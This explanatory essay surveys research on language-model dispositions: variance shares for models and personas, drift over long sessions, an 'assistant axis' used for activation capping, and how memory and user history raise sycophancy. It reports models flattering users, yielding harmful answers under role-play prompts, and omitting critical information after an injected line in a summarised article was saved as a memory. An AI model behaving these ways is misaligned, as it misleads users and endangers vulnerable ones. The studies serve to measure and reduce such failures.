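This is good evidence that these models have specific tendencies fixed in their weights, not just a general inclination to give high or low ratings. The tendencies are also repeatable. Even if the other 51% were all noise, a model's deviations would correlate at about .25 between two single runs, and at about .62 between two five-run averages.

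But "repeatable" here means that a model tends to give the same rating when someone starts the same conversation again. Each conversation began without earlier turns, stored memory or an operator's instructions, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern would last through a month of accumulated context. The researchers also turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, which coding assistants normally use. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict any other behaviour. For example, a model that rates "deadline" as an unusually exciting word may not be more likely to skip tests when it has a deadline.

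The wording of the request is another possible source of the interaction. Each scale had one prompt template (two for the pleasantness scale), so a model's reaction to a word counts as part of its individuality even if it occurs only under that wording. A small study suggests that this could matter a lot. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations. The study used five methods of asking, including a forced choice between two outcomes and a request to predict the model's own choice, and repeated everything five times. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the method and 12.4% was consistent across methods. In simulated data without any effect of method, the method-dependent share rarely exceeded 36.5%.

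Hung's main analysis covers only five of the eight models because the others gave too many unusable answers. A model's opinions about shutdown may also be less settled than its sense of which words are funny, so the same proportions may not hold for word ratings. Still, a tester who varies only the model and the situation can't know how much of the interaction between them comes from the model and holds across wordings.

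### Why a variance share is not a constant

The 16.9% depends on which words were rated as well as on the models, so it isn't a fact about these ten models alone, or about language models in general. In the invented example, if we drop the word pillow and repeat the calculation with thunder and exam, the words, the models and the interaction each account for exactly a third of the variance. The two models haven't changed, but the two remaining words are more alike, so differences between words make up less of the total.

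The same thing explains some apparently contradictory results about personas. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) combined five models with five personas and had the 25 combinations judge one another's answers for kindness. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD and gave them a symptom questionnaire. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had models play police officers and choose what to do in difficult situations.

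| What the researchers scored | What they varied | Persona | Model | Scenario | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness of answers | 5 models, 5 personas | 79% | 21% | not separated | none |
| Self-reported ADHD symptoms | 7 models, 4 persona conditions, 3 wordings | 92.3% | 0.3% | not varied | 6.8% |
| Choices in police work | many police officers, many scenarios | 3.75% | not separated | 38.9% | 57.3% |

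The persona might seem to matter far more than the model in the first two rows, but hardly at all in the third.

The 92.3% comes mostly from the choice of personas. The prompts specified how severe the model's ADHD was, and the questionnaire then asked about the same symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 36, the low, moderate and high personas averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. These differences are so large that other factors account for little of the variation in scores. If the researchers had compared only the moderate persona with the default condition, which had no persona and averaged 14.7, the persona's share would have been about 17%, based on their own figures for the spread of scores.

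The 0.3% figure for the model is also misleading. With the moderate persona, average scores ranged from 15.7 for Claude to 22.1 for GPT OSS, a larger gap than the one between the moderate persona and no persona. The study's equation has a term for each model's overall level but none for the interaction between model and persona, so a difference between models that appears with only one persona goes into the residual.

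The kindness study counted the interaction between model and persona as part of the persona's share instead. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's scores over its personas, took the variance of those averages as the model's share, and assigned the rest to the persona. Suppose one model scores 1 with a corporate persona and 3 with an empathetic one, while another scores 3 and 1. Both models average 2, and so do both personas, so the whole difference is an interaction, but the calculation would still give the persona 100%. The 79% is therefore an upper limit on the effect that the personas had in common across models. It also depends on which personas and models were chosen. The personas included an empathetic one and a corporate one, while the models were five commercial assistants whose developers had all trained them to be helpful.

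Yost and colleagues used almost the reverse of the ADHD study's design. Their personas differed in temperament and life story but were all police officers, while the scenarios ranged from administrative reports to mental health crises. It isn't surprising, then, that the scenario explained ten times as much of the variation in choices as the persona did. These shares also depend on how the researchers turned choices into numbers, because each scenario offered six courses of action with no natural order.

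The remaining 57.3% includes any tendency of a particular officer to react in a particular way to a particular scenario. Yost and colleagues argue that it is not just noise, because when they took each officer's most common choice from five runs, only 5.3% of cases had a tie. This is weak evidence, since a three-to-two split is also inconsistent but doesn't count as a tie.

A comparison with people suggests they may nevertheless be right. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses a survey in which people answered the same questions on two occasions. Once the average answer to each question was removed, people's general levels accounted for 6.4% of the variance, their stable reactions to particular questions for 54.8%, and transient variation for 37.5%. If we likewise remove the scenario's share from the police study, the officers' general level accounts for 6.1% of what remains, almost the same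 as in people. The human survey kept its two occasions separate, so the rest of its variance could be divided into stable reactions and transient variation.

Changing the group of models can have just as large an effect. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran simulated social networks whose members were language models with assigned personas, and measured how many comments each member's posts attracted. In networks with two kinds of model, the model explained 10.2% of the variance and the persona 8.6%. With four kinds, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. The networks with four kinds also had twice as many members, so the number of models may not be the only reason for the difference. But they also repeated the two-model analysis without the networks that contained a given model. The variance explained by the model fell from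 10.2% to 2.3% when they left out GLM-4, and rose to 25.2% when they left out Magistral.

Adding a factor can also reassign variance that would otherwise be attributed to something else. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two language models rewrite the same complaints in the styles of different people, and measured how the decision about a remedy changed. Style effects that were the same in both models' rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of the variance. Differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47.1%, and particular combinations of complaint, style and rewriting model accounted for another 38.9%. With only one rewriting model, that 38.9% would have been indistinguishable from an effect of style, and by these figures style would have seemed to explain about three quarters of the variance.

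Percentages of variance are not always shares of the same total. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether models encourage users to form a one-sided attachment to them, attributes 3.1% of the random variation to the character of the simulated user. The conditions that the researchers set up explained 42.8% of the total variance, so the character's share of the total was about 1.8%. A small share can also correspond to a noticeable effect, because variance is a squared quantity. In the same study, the standard deviation between characters was about a fifth of the residual standard deviation, which was too large to meet the definition of negligible that the researchers had set in advance.

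Finally, a share depends on who scores the responses. When other models rated what the ADHD personas had written about their working day, the model's share rose from 0.3% to 2.6%. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) points out more generally that a variance component describes responses collected and scored in one particular way. Its scoring program was trained on tweets, but many of the answers were long lists, so an apparent effect of language might come partly from the scorer.

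For the payment company, a statement such as "memory explains 40% of skipped tests" would mean little without a list of the memories, models and requests tested. A difference in rates, such as 30% with the note and 10% without it, also depends on the conditions, but adding a more extreme note to the comparison does not shrink it.

### Signatures or sensitivity to context

Several studies from 2026 look for situation-behaviour patterns in language models. Most do not meet the camp study's conditions for a signature, which are that the pattern differs between individuals and recurs in a separate set of observations.

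In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave agents the same personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. Agents with opposite prompts, such as a sociable and a reserved one, differed most in small talk and in a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire. They differed less in a dispute over a refund and when comforting someone. This resembles the difference between weak and strong situations, and Han and colleagues suggest, following whole trait theory, that such variation may be flexible adaptation rather than inconsistency. The study shows sensitivity to context, but it compared prompts, not models, and did not check whether an agent's own profile recurred in a second set of conversations.

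In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) told two small models to show high or low levels of a personality trait and recorded which of their internal units became active. The activity was similar for questions on the same topic and differed between topics, which they describe as situation-behaviour consistency. Some of that similarity is expected because questions on the same topic share vocabulary. Their plotting method also favours neat clusters, because it looks for the directions that best separate groups labelled in advance. The clusters show activity within one model, so they can't show that two models have different patterns of behaviour.

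Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, found something closer to a conventional trait. In one small model, they identified an internal feature for each of five broad personality traits. Strengthening or weakening a feature moved the model's choices in the expected direction across varied situations. This is useful evidence that one internal cause can affect behaviour in many places, but these interventions don't show how the unmodified model differs from others.

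The words "signature" and "if-then" can mean something weaker than they did at the camp. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses "signature" for a model's profile of scores on psychological questionnaires. These profiles differed between models but also depended on context. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) builds if-then patterns from Mischel and Shoda's theory into simulated people. Finding those patterns in the output would show that the design worked, not that a model already had them.

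The word ratings come closest to the camp study in design. All the models rated the same words, the analysis removed both the shared judgement and each model's general level, and the remaining differences recurred when the ratings were repeated. But rating a word is a very limited kind of behaviour.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is the nearest equivalent for behaviour that matters more. It compares models on four safety benchmarks, including one for sycophancy. Each model ran inside four scaffolds, which are programs that organise how a model works through a task. In the complete data for five models, the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance. A pattern counts towards this interaction only to the extent that it holds across scaffolds, so the models seem to have had different weak points that partly persisted when the scaffold changed.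 However, the estimates are very rough because they come from only five models and four benchmarks. The study's coefficient for how well a model's overall safety score would generalise was .25, with a 95% interval from 0 to .88.

None of these designs gave the models different histories, and there is reason to think this matters. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares what 11 models said about themselves with what they did. Several models almost never gave way to the user after describing themselves as independent in the same session. When the self-description took place in a separate session, the same models gave way 75 to 100% of the time. The reversal was nearly complete in Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, though their stereotyping hardly changed. A tester who used only one kind of session would have concluded that these three models were either very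 sycophantic or not sycophantic at all, depending on which kind.

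## Drift in long conversations, measured in three ways

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour as a conversation or task grows longer. A tester can check for it by giving the model a questionnaire at intervals, having observers rate its replies, or measuring its internal activity if the weights are public. These methods often disagree, so whether a tester finds drift depends partly on the method used.

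### Students who described themselves the same way throughout

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, assessed the same conversations with both questionnaires and observers. They told five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast) to play students with a low, moderate or high level of ADHD symptoms. Each student talked with a friend about the school day for nine turns. After every third turn, the student filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire in a copy of the conversation, so its answers could not influence later turns. Three language models that did not know the assigned level rated the symptoms visible in those three turns. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

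In the unscripted conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the friend and asked open questions. In the scripted ones, the friend's side consisted of nine fixed messages about lectures, group work and homework. The student replied freely in both. The scores changed as follows between the third turn and the ninth:

| Assigned symptoms | Questionnaire, unscripted | Observers, unscripted | Questionnaire, scripted | Observers, scripted |
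|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +0.1 | −4.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Moderate | −0.3 | −2.8 | +1.2 | −0.1 |

Students with low symptoms hardly changed, but observers had rated them near zero from the start, so their scores had little room to fall.

The scripted students' personas did not fade over nine turns, so the length of the conversation cannot be the whole cause of the drift. The topics the friend asked about seem to matter more. An open conversation about school can move on to lunch or weekend plans, which give a student few chances to lose concentration or interrupt someone, and observers can rate only what they see. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues accept that the falling scores may reflect fewer opportunities to show the symptoms.

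Comparing behavior in different situations at different times mixes temporal stability with cross-situational consistency. The camp researchers avoided this problem by comparing a child's reaction to teasing with the same child's reaction to teasing later on. The scripted conversations come close to doing that, but the unscripted ones compare different situations. For example, a coding assistant that mentions tests all morning and never in the afternoon may have spent the afternoon on documentation, where there was nothing to test.

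The scripted questions were about the student's inner experience in situations where ADHD symptoms are likely, so they may have revived a fading persona each time instead of revealing an intact one. A tester could measure how much an unscripted conversation changes a model by copying the conversation at several points and putting the same question to each copy. The researchers did this with the questionnaire but not with behaviour.

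They also analysed the scripted and unscripted conversations separately but did not test the difference between them. The average change per three turns was −1.13 points in one and −0.02 in the other. This gap is more than fifteen times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A version set in a workplace gave the same pattern.

Questionnaire scores and observer ratings differed even without a long conversation. In single written accounts of a school day, models told "You are a student" with no mention of symptoms scored 18.2 on the questionnaire, and models assigned moderate symptoms scored 18.0, so the questionnaire alone could not have distinguished the two groups. Observers rated the first group 4.4 and the second 16.6. Some of that gap may come from the writing task, which mentioned ADHD only to models with assigned symptoms.

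In an earlier experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran unscripted 18-turn conversations with seven models. The experiment was part of the study that attributed 92.3% of the variance in questionnaire scores to the persona. Observers' ratings of high-symptom personas fell by 3.5 points on average, while questionnaire scores rose by 0.2. The ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama 3.3 70B and only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

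This difference may come from the models' dispositions, but GPT 5.1 and Claude may also have ended up in different conversations. In an unscripted conversation, the partner responds to what the model has just written, so each model's replies affect its later input. Inter-rater reliability also fell from .83 to .69 as the conversations went on, although that could be because the personas had become more alike.

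### When a questionnaire predicts behaviour

A model's self-report can predict its behavior, but only under fairly narrow conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested these conditions in 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. It also found that several models' sycophancy reversed between two kinds of session.

The researchers compared two questionnaires. One measured five broad personality traits, such as conscientiousness. The other followed the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions about a specific act best predict whether they will do it. It asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. The models then did four tasks measuring risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias.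 Each model repeated the procedure under 54 slightly different combinations of settings and wording, so the researchers could check whether its behaviour varied with its answers.

The broad traits predicted almost nothing. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, their best average correlations with behaviour were .06 to .07. The specific questions did much better when the model answered them in the same session as the task:

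| Task | Specific questions and behaviour, same session | Specific questions and behaviour, separate sessions | Behaviour in one kind of session and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared once the model could no longer read its own answers. The answers were fairly repeatable, correlating .59 between the two kinds of session, but the behaviour was not. The questionnaire acted as a prompt, because its questions described a policy and models that evaluated a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. A tester who gives an assistant a questionnaire every ten turns and leaves the answers in the conversation adds to the accumulated context whose effect they want to measure. Having the simulated students answer in a copy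 of the conversation avoids this problem.

Implicit bias shows a different failure, in which a model's disposition is very stable but its description of that disposition is wrong. Models' behaviour on this task was almost identical in both kinds of session, as we would expect from a disposition fixed by training. But the more firmly a model said it intended to categorise without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were.

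The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions when the researchers pooled the tasks. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Assigning detailed personas did not produce a clearly positive correlation in any of the other nine models. Personas made the self-descriptions more repeatable in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but no better at predicting behaviour. A company that gives its assistant a name and a character therefore has reason to distrust a steady self-description.

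*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) found a similar gap after simulated life events. Eight models played 100 personas and answered a 44-item personality questionnaire before and after each persona went through 11 events. Without events, scores moved by only 0.025 to 0.080 points on a retest. Events moved them more, and the changes held up when the researchers reworded the prompts. The questionnaire was a good instrument by the usual standards, but changes in its scores correlated only .003 to .105 with changes in the same personas' decisions in concrete scenarios. Noise in the decisions would also lower these correlations, but a tester could not use the questionnaire to predict which personas would start to decide differently.

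An assistant's own account of having changed is even weaker evidence. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audited Lita, an AI companion whose memory included a store of statements about itself. One was that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations, but the process meant to add to the store had never run while people were using the companion. Only one participant in the study agreed with the statement, so in this case the users' impressions were a better guide than Lita's description of itself.

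### The agent that stopped being Paul

Self-description can also change while behaviour stays constant, the reverse of the cases so far. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent named Paul that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. A scheduled "heartbeat" message regularly prompted the agent to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, its user greeted it through the chat service Discord. The agent replied as though Paul were someone else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord.

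Fraile Navarro tested the obvious explanation, which was that the agent had drifted as dozens of automated "heartbeat" exchanges gradually crowded out the persona. The tests replayed the conversation, including the heartbeats, with Paul's description in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which a model reads before the conversation). The agent remained Paul in all 46 tests.

The software was at fault because it supplied the description when a session started but left it out when the session resumed. In a logged example, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this error, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none of 20 when the description was present on every turn. It failed in all ten sessions that had only one heartbeat, and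 more heartbeats did not make failure more likely. Restoring the description brought Paul back in ten of ten sessions.

The history mattered as well as the prompt. When the prompt went missing after a conversation with a person that had many references to Paul, rather than after a heartbeat, the agent remained Paul in all 20 sessions. So the two factors interacted. Either the system prompt or the right kind of history could sustain the persona, and it failed when both were missing.

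In the original incident, the user contradicted the agent and it seemed to recover. Fraile Navarro repeated the contradiction in the 37 failed sessions, and ordinary conversation resumed in 13. In a later replication, agents that had recovered in this way were asked, "who am I talking to right now?" One of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. These figures use a revised coding scheme because the coders had disagreed about some answers. The original scheme gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

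An observer rating only ordinary conversation would have missed the change, and a reader of the transcript could not have found the cause, because the missing text was never in it. The experiments used only Claude Opus 4.5, but the same kind of software error could affect any assistant. If the payment company's rule about testing is in a system prompt that disappears when a session resumes, the assistant may seem to grow careless over the day. To rule this out, someone has to record exactly what the program sends to the model on each turn.

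### A direction inside the model

A measurement inside the model does not depend on what the model says about itself or what the user asks about. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one in *The Assistant Axis* for three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. While a model writes, each layer of the network represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The researchers looked for a direction in that space that separates the default assistant from other characters.

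They began with 275 roles, ranging from consultant and debugger to ghost and swarm. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded those that did not play it. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one point per role. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies, and calculated

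v = a − r

The average point for the default assistant is a, and the average over the roles that the model played fully is r. The difference between them, v, is the assistant axis. The reading for a new reply is how far its activations lie along this axis.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, the assistant's average is (5, 2), and the roles' average is (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the axis points along the first dimension. A reply at (4, 7) has a reading of 4, close to the assistant's 5, while a reply at (1, 7) has a reading of 1, the same as the roles' average. The second dimension does not affect the reading, although it might represent something important, such as the topic.

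Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The analysis did not use labels showing which point was the assistant, but its main direction was similar to the axis in all three models. Professional roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. The default assistant was near the professional extreme. These results make it less likely that the axis is an accident of how the researchers defined it.

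Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining, when models learn to predict text. The researchers extracted the axis from the finished versions of two models, one of them Gemma, and used it to alter the activations of versions without the later assistant training. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made these models complete sentences such as "My job is to" with more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

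### Which conversations move the reading

Lu and colleagues looked for drift by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant end throughout conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI.

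The researchers found that the meaning of the user's latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the reading, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the reading changed from one reply to the next. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before. A conversation that becomes steadily more emotional can produce a steadily falling reading, which looks like an accumulating effect on a graph, even if each reply responds mainly to the latest message. That would make much of the apparent drift an effect of the prompt, though this analysis can't fully separate the two because the user's messages also depend on what came before.

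The movement can reverse quickly. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of an information broker who deals in insider tips, and its reading dropped. The reading rose again when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, even though the insider-trading role was still in its context and it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

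### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then tried to stop models from moving too far, a method they call activation capping. At chosen layers, they replaced the activations h according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ is the reading, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If the reading is above τ, the subtraction gives a positive number, so the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If the reading is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. With τ = 3, the invented reply at (1, 7) would become (3, 7).

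The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers roughly 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. The best settings cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation without capping, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. When the same user messages were replayed with capping, it recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

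These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that something along this direction affects what the model writes, because the researchers changed the activations and the behaviour changed with them. However, a model's position along the direction does not directly measure harmfulness. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, the position on one turn correlated between .39 and .52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next.

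As with the sycophancy pattern that Marks and colleagues discuss, a low reading on the axis does not show whether training, memory or the prompt produced it. Capping does not identify the cause either, since it can suppress a behaviour whatever caused it. In the experiments with simulated users, the movement must have come from the conversation because there was no stored memory or system prompt, but the axis alone could not have shown this.

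The axis also captures only part of the variance in activations, since all the persona directions together accounted for 19 to 34% of it during ordinary chats. The three models were not among the most capable even when the study appeared, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Users of a commercial assistant cannot make this measurement because they have no access to its activations.

### Long coding sessions and the label on a memory

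*ContextEcho* (2026) scored the output of 23 newer frontier models from 10 organisations after long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially, mostly in tone and in how they described themselves. The study compared each model's scores with its own scores after filler material, so the results do not simply reflect how models usually answer the test questions. Neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model was enough to predict how far it would drift.

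The studies measured different things, which is why this result seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues took readings while models answered coding questions, in conversations of at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* examined much longer sessions and found drift mainly in behaviour that ordinary coding requests seldom call for. A model could write normal code for hours and still give an unusual answer when asked what it was.

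Compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary, did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) just before the test largely did. This is useful to operators, but it does not show that the exchange reversed the session's effects. Models that had hardly drifted also scored near the maximum after the exchange, so it probably pushes any model towards the usual assistant tone.

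Testers can also vary the memory directly. *RealCompanion* (2026) used the histories of ten people who had talked with a companion app for 36 to 120 days, and gave a model different parts of those histories before it answered their messages. About 3.4% of a representative sample of messages needed anything from outside the current thread. With no history to read, the model never referred to the past when a message did not call for it, but it brought up the past unnecessarily in 60.8% of its replies when it received ten earlier messages regardless of their relevance.

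The wording around the memory also had an effect. The researchers gave the model ten messages found by a keyword search, labelled either "retrieved memories" or "earlier turns from this chat". The model used them 10 to 14 percentage points more often when they were labelled as memories, even when the user's message did not require any memory. Many products add a similar heading when they load stored notes, so switching memory on changes the instructions as well as the content. To measure the effect of the content alone, a tester has to keep the heading the same.

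## Flattery before and after two weeks of a user's conversations

Switching on an assistant's memory can lengthen its context, add information about the user and add instructions to personalise answers. Any of these might make a model more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* by collecting real conversations and asking models the same questions with and without those conversations in context.

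### Real histories and invented conflicts

For two weeks, 38 students at 11 American colleges used a chatbot on the researchers' website for their everyday questions. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. Students sent an average of 90 queries. Their conversation histories averaged 34,416 tokens and ranged from 4,379 to 116,129.

The researchers took their test questions from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose ten posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and had ChatGPT rewrite them so that any student could plausibly have asked them. Each rewritten post ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o labeled answers as sycophantic if they did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators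 on 81.5% of a sample of 300 answers.

The participants had not been in these conflicts, so their histories could hardly show who was to blame. If a model became more agreeable after reading a history, it was not because it had learned something that excused the user. The rewriting may have removed details that made the original writers look bad, so it is hard to say what the right rate of agreement would be. This does not affect comparisons between conditions, because the questions were the same in each.

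### What each comparison isolates

The models answered in four conditions:

- with no earlier context
- after synthetic conversations, which were short exchanges about facts and writing, produced by ChatGPT and joined at random until they matched one participant's history in length
- after a participant's real conversations
- with a profile, a condensed set of facts about the participant, along with an instruction to personalise the answer

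If the researchers had compared only the real conversations with no context, they could not have interpreted an increase. The model might have picked up something about the user, or any long context might have had the same effect. The synthetic conversations are as long as the real ones but contain nothing about the user, so the increase can be split in two:

real − none = (synthetic − none) + (real − synthetic)

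The difference between synthetic conversations and no conversations estimates the effect of a long context, and the difference between real and synthetic conversations estimates the effect of this user's content. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate of sycophantic answers rose by 12 percentage points with real conversations and by 9 with synthetic ones, a difference of 3 points for the user's content. For GPT 4.1 Mini, the increases were 4 and 5 points, so the user's content showed no added effect. For Llama 4 Scout, they were 25 and 15, so the user's content may have added about 10.

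Jain and colleagues were surprised that synthetic conversations about no particular user could have this effect. In an MIT article (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*), Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the synthetic conversations also contained many replies from an obliging assistant, which the models may have imitated. To isolate length, a tester would have to give a model short and long versions of the same kind of material.

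The Llama figures are also less reliable than the others. The researchers excluded contexts that made Llama produce gibberish, which removed 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones. The remaining sets may no longer match in length.

The profile condition is harder to interpret because the profile is much shorter than the real conversations, keeps only what seemed worth remembering about the user, and comes with the instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues think the instruction may have mattered more than the information. They could have checked by giving the models the same instruction with an irrelevant profile, and the same profile without the instruction.

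*Remembered as Brief* (2026) used a tighter control on newer models. The models summarised a news article, one version of which contained a line addressed to AI assistants. A model could save this line as if the user had asked for short answers without warnings. Gemini's later answers left out critical information in 93% of cases after the version with the line and 21% after the version without it. The figures were 84% and 7% for DeepSeek, and 34% and 11% for GLM. Because the versions differed only by that line, having had an earlier session cannot by itself explain the gap.

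### How much the models changed

This table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the increase, in percentage points, with each kind of material from the user:

| Model | No context | Real conversations | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
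| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

All five models answered the same questions after the same real histories, so when one changes by 25 points and another by 2, the difference must come from the models, apart from chance and minor settings such as how much randomness the program allows. The histories caused the increase, but how much a history changes a model's answers is itself a disposition, and a test without context cannot detect it.

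Without context, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models. With a profile, its rate was about 75%, the second highest after GPT 4.1 Mini's. GPT 5.1 was in the middle without context and had the lowest rate with a profile. A leaderboard based on isolated questions would therefore be a poor guide for a company choosing a model for a product with memory.

This resembles the crossing profiles of the coding assistants P and Q, but the study did not test whether each model's pattern recurs. The researchers could test this by splitting the 38 histories in half and checking whether the same models change most in both halves.

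Some of the differences in the table may reflect how close each model's starting rate was to 100%. GPT 4.1 Mini started at 73%, so its rate could have risen by at most 27 points. The profile raised it by 16 points, or 59% of the possible increase. Gemini's increase was 64% of what was possible and Claude's was 52%, so these three models may have been about equally susceptible to a profile. A ceiling can't explain the result for GPT 5.1, whose rate could have risen by 59 points.

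The profiles may also have differed between models. Jain and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for Llama's result, that Llama may be bad at building profiles, which implies that it wrote its own. If so, the increase could occur either because a model writes flattering profiles or because it is easily influenced by them. The same problem arises when an assistant writes its own memory notes. It doesn't arise with the real conversations, because every model read the same text.

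### How far the results reach

Each model gave 1,140 answers for each kind of context, minus Llama's exclusions, but these came from only 38 histories, all belonging to students. The researchers' equation includes separate terms for men and for liberals, so as written, its main figures for the effect of a user's context describe only the eight participants who were neither. The terms for gender and politics were not statistically significant, so the other thirty may well have had similar results, but a sizeable difference could go undetected in groups this small.

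GPT 4.1 Mini wrote the assistant's side of all the real conversations. A history of Claude's or Gemini's replies might have had a different effect. The researchers also built the profiles with a simple published method, because developers do not give outside testers access to their commercial memory systems.

All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages are not a sound basis for choosing a model today. GPT 5.1 was the newest of the five, but its result alone doesn't show that models are improving. Sycophancy can also get worse between versions, as it did with a ChatGPT update in 2025. The comparison with synthetic conversations is just as useful for new models, and *Remembered as Brief* suggests that some of these still respond very strongly to what is in memory.

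### Political views

Jain and colleagues also studied whether models mirror a user's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the American government could adopt on a topic such as immigration or taxes, once with the participant's conversations and once without. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). They also rated how accurately the model had guessed those views from their conversations.

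Conversations alone did not significantly change the average rating (+0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini). Ratings rose only where the model could infer the user's politics. They were about 0.40 higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model guessed the user's views very accurately than when it declined to guess. This makes sense because a model can tell any user that they did nothing wrong, but it needs to know a user's politics to mirror them.

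However, the study did not randomly assign participants to be easy or hard to guess. The same people rated both the guesses and the explanations, so anyone who gives high ratings to everything would strengthen the apparent link, and the equation has no term that would fully remove this effect. The study also had no synthetic condition for politics, although it is hard to see how random conversations could have revealed a participant's views.

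### What the user contributes

A model's agreement with users in the personal conflicts did not depend significantly on the user's gender or politics, or on how well the model had understood the user's personality. *CoMPASS*, which measures whether models encourage emotional attachment rather than whether they flatter, gives a similar result for simulated users. A language model played a student, a fiction writer, a lawyer and a widowed retiree. Each character talked with eight models for up to 12 turns, following one of five scripts. In the control script, the user stayed on ordinary topics. In the others, the user increasingly treated the assistant as a person, grew attached to it, relied on it for decisions, or did all three.

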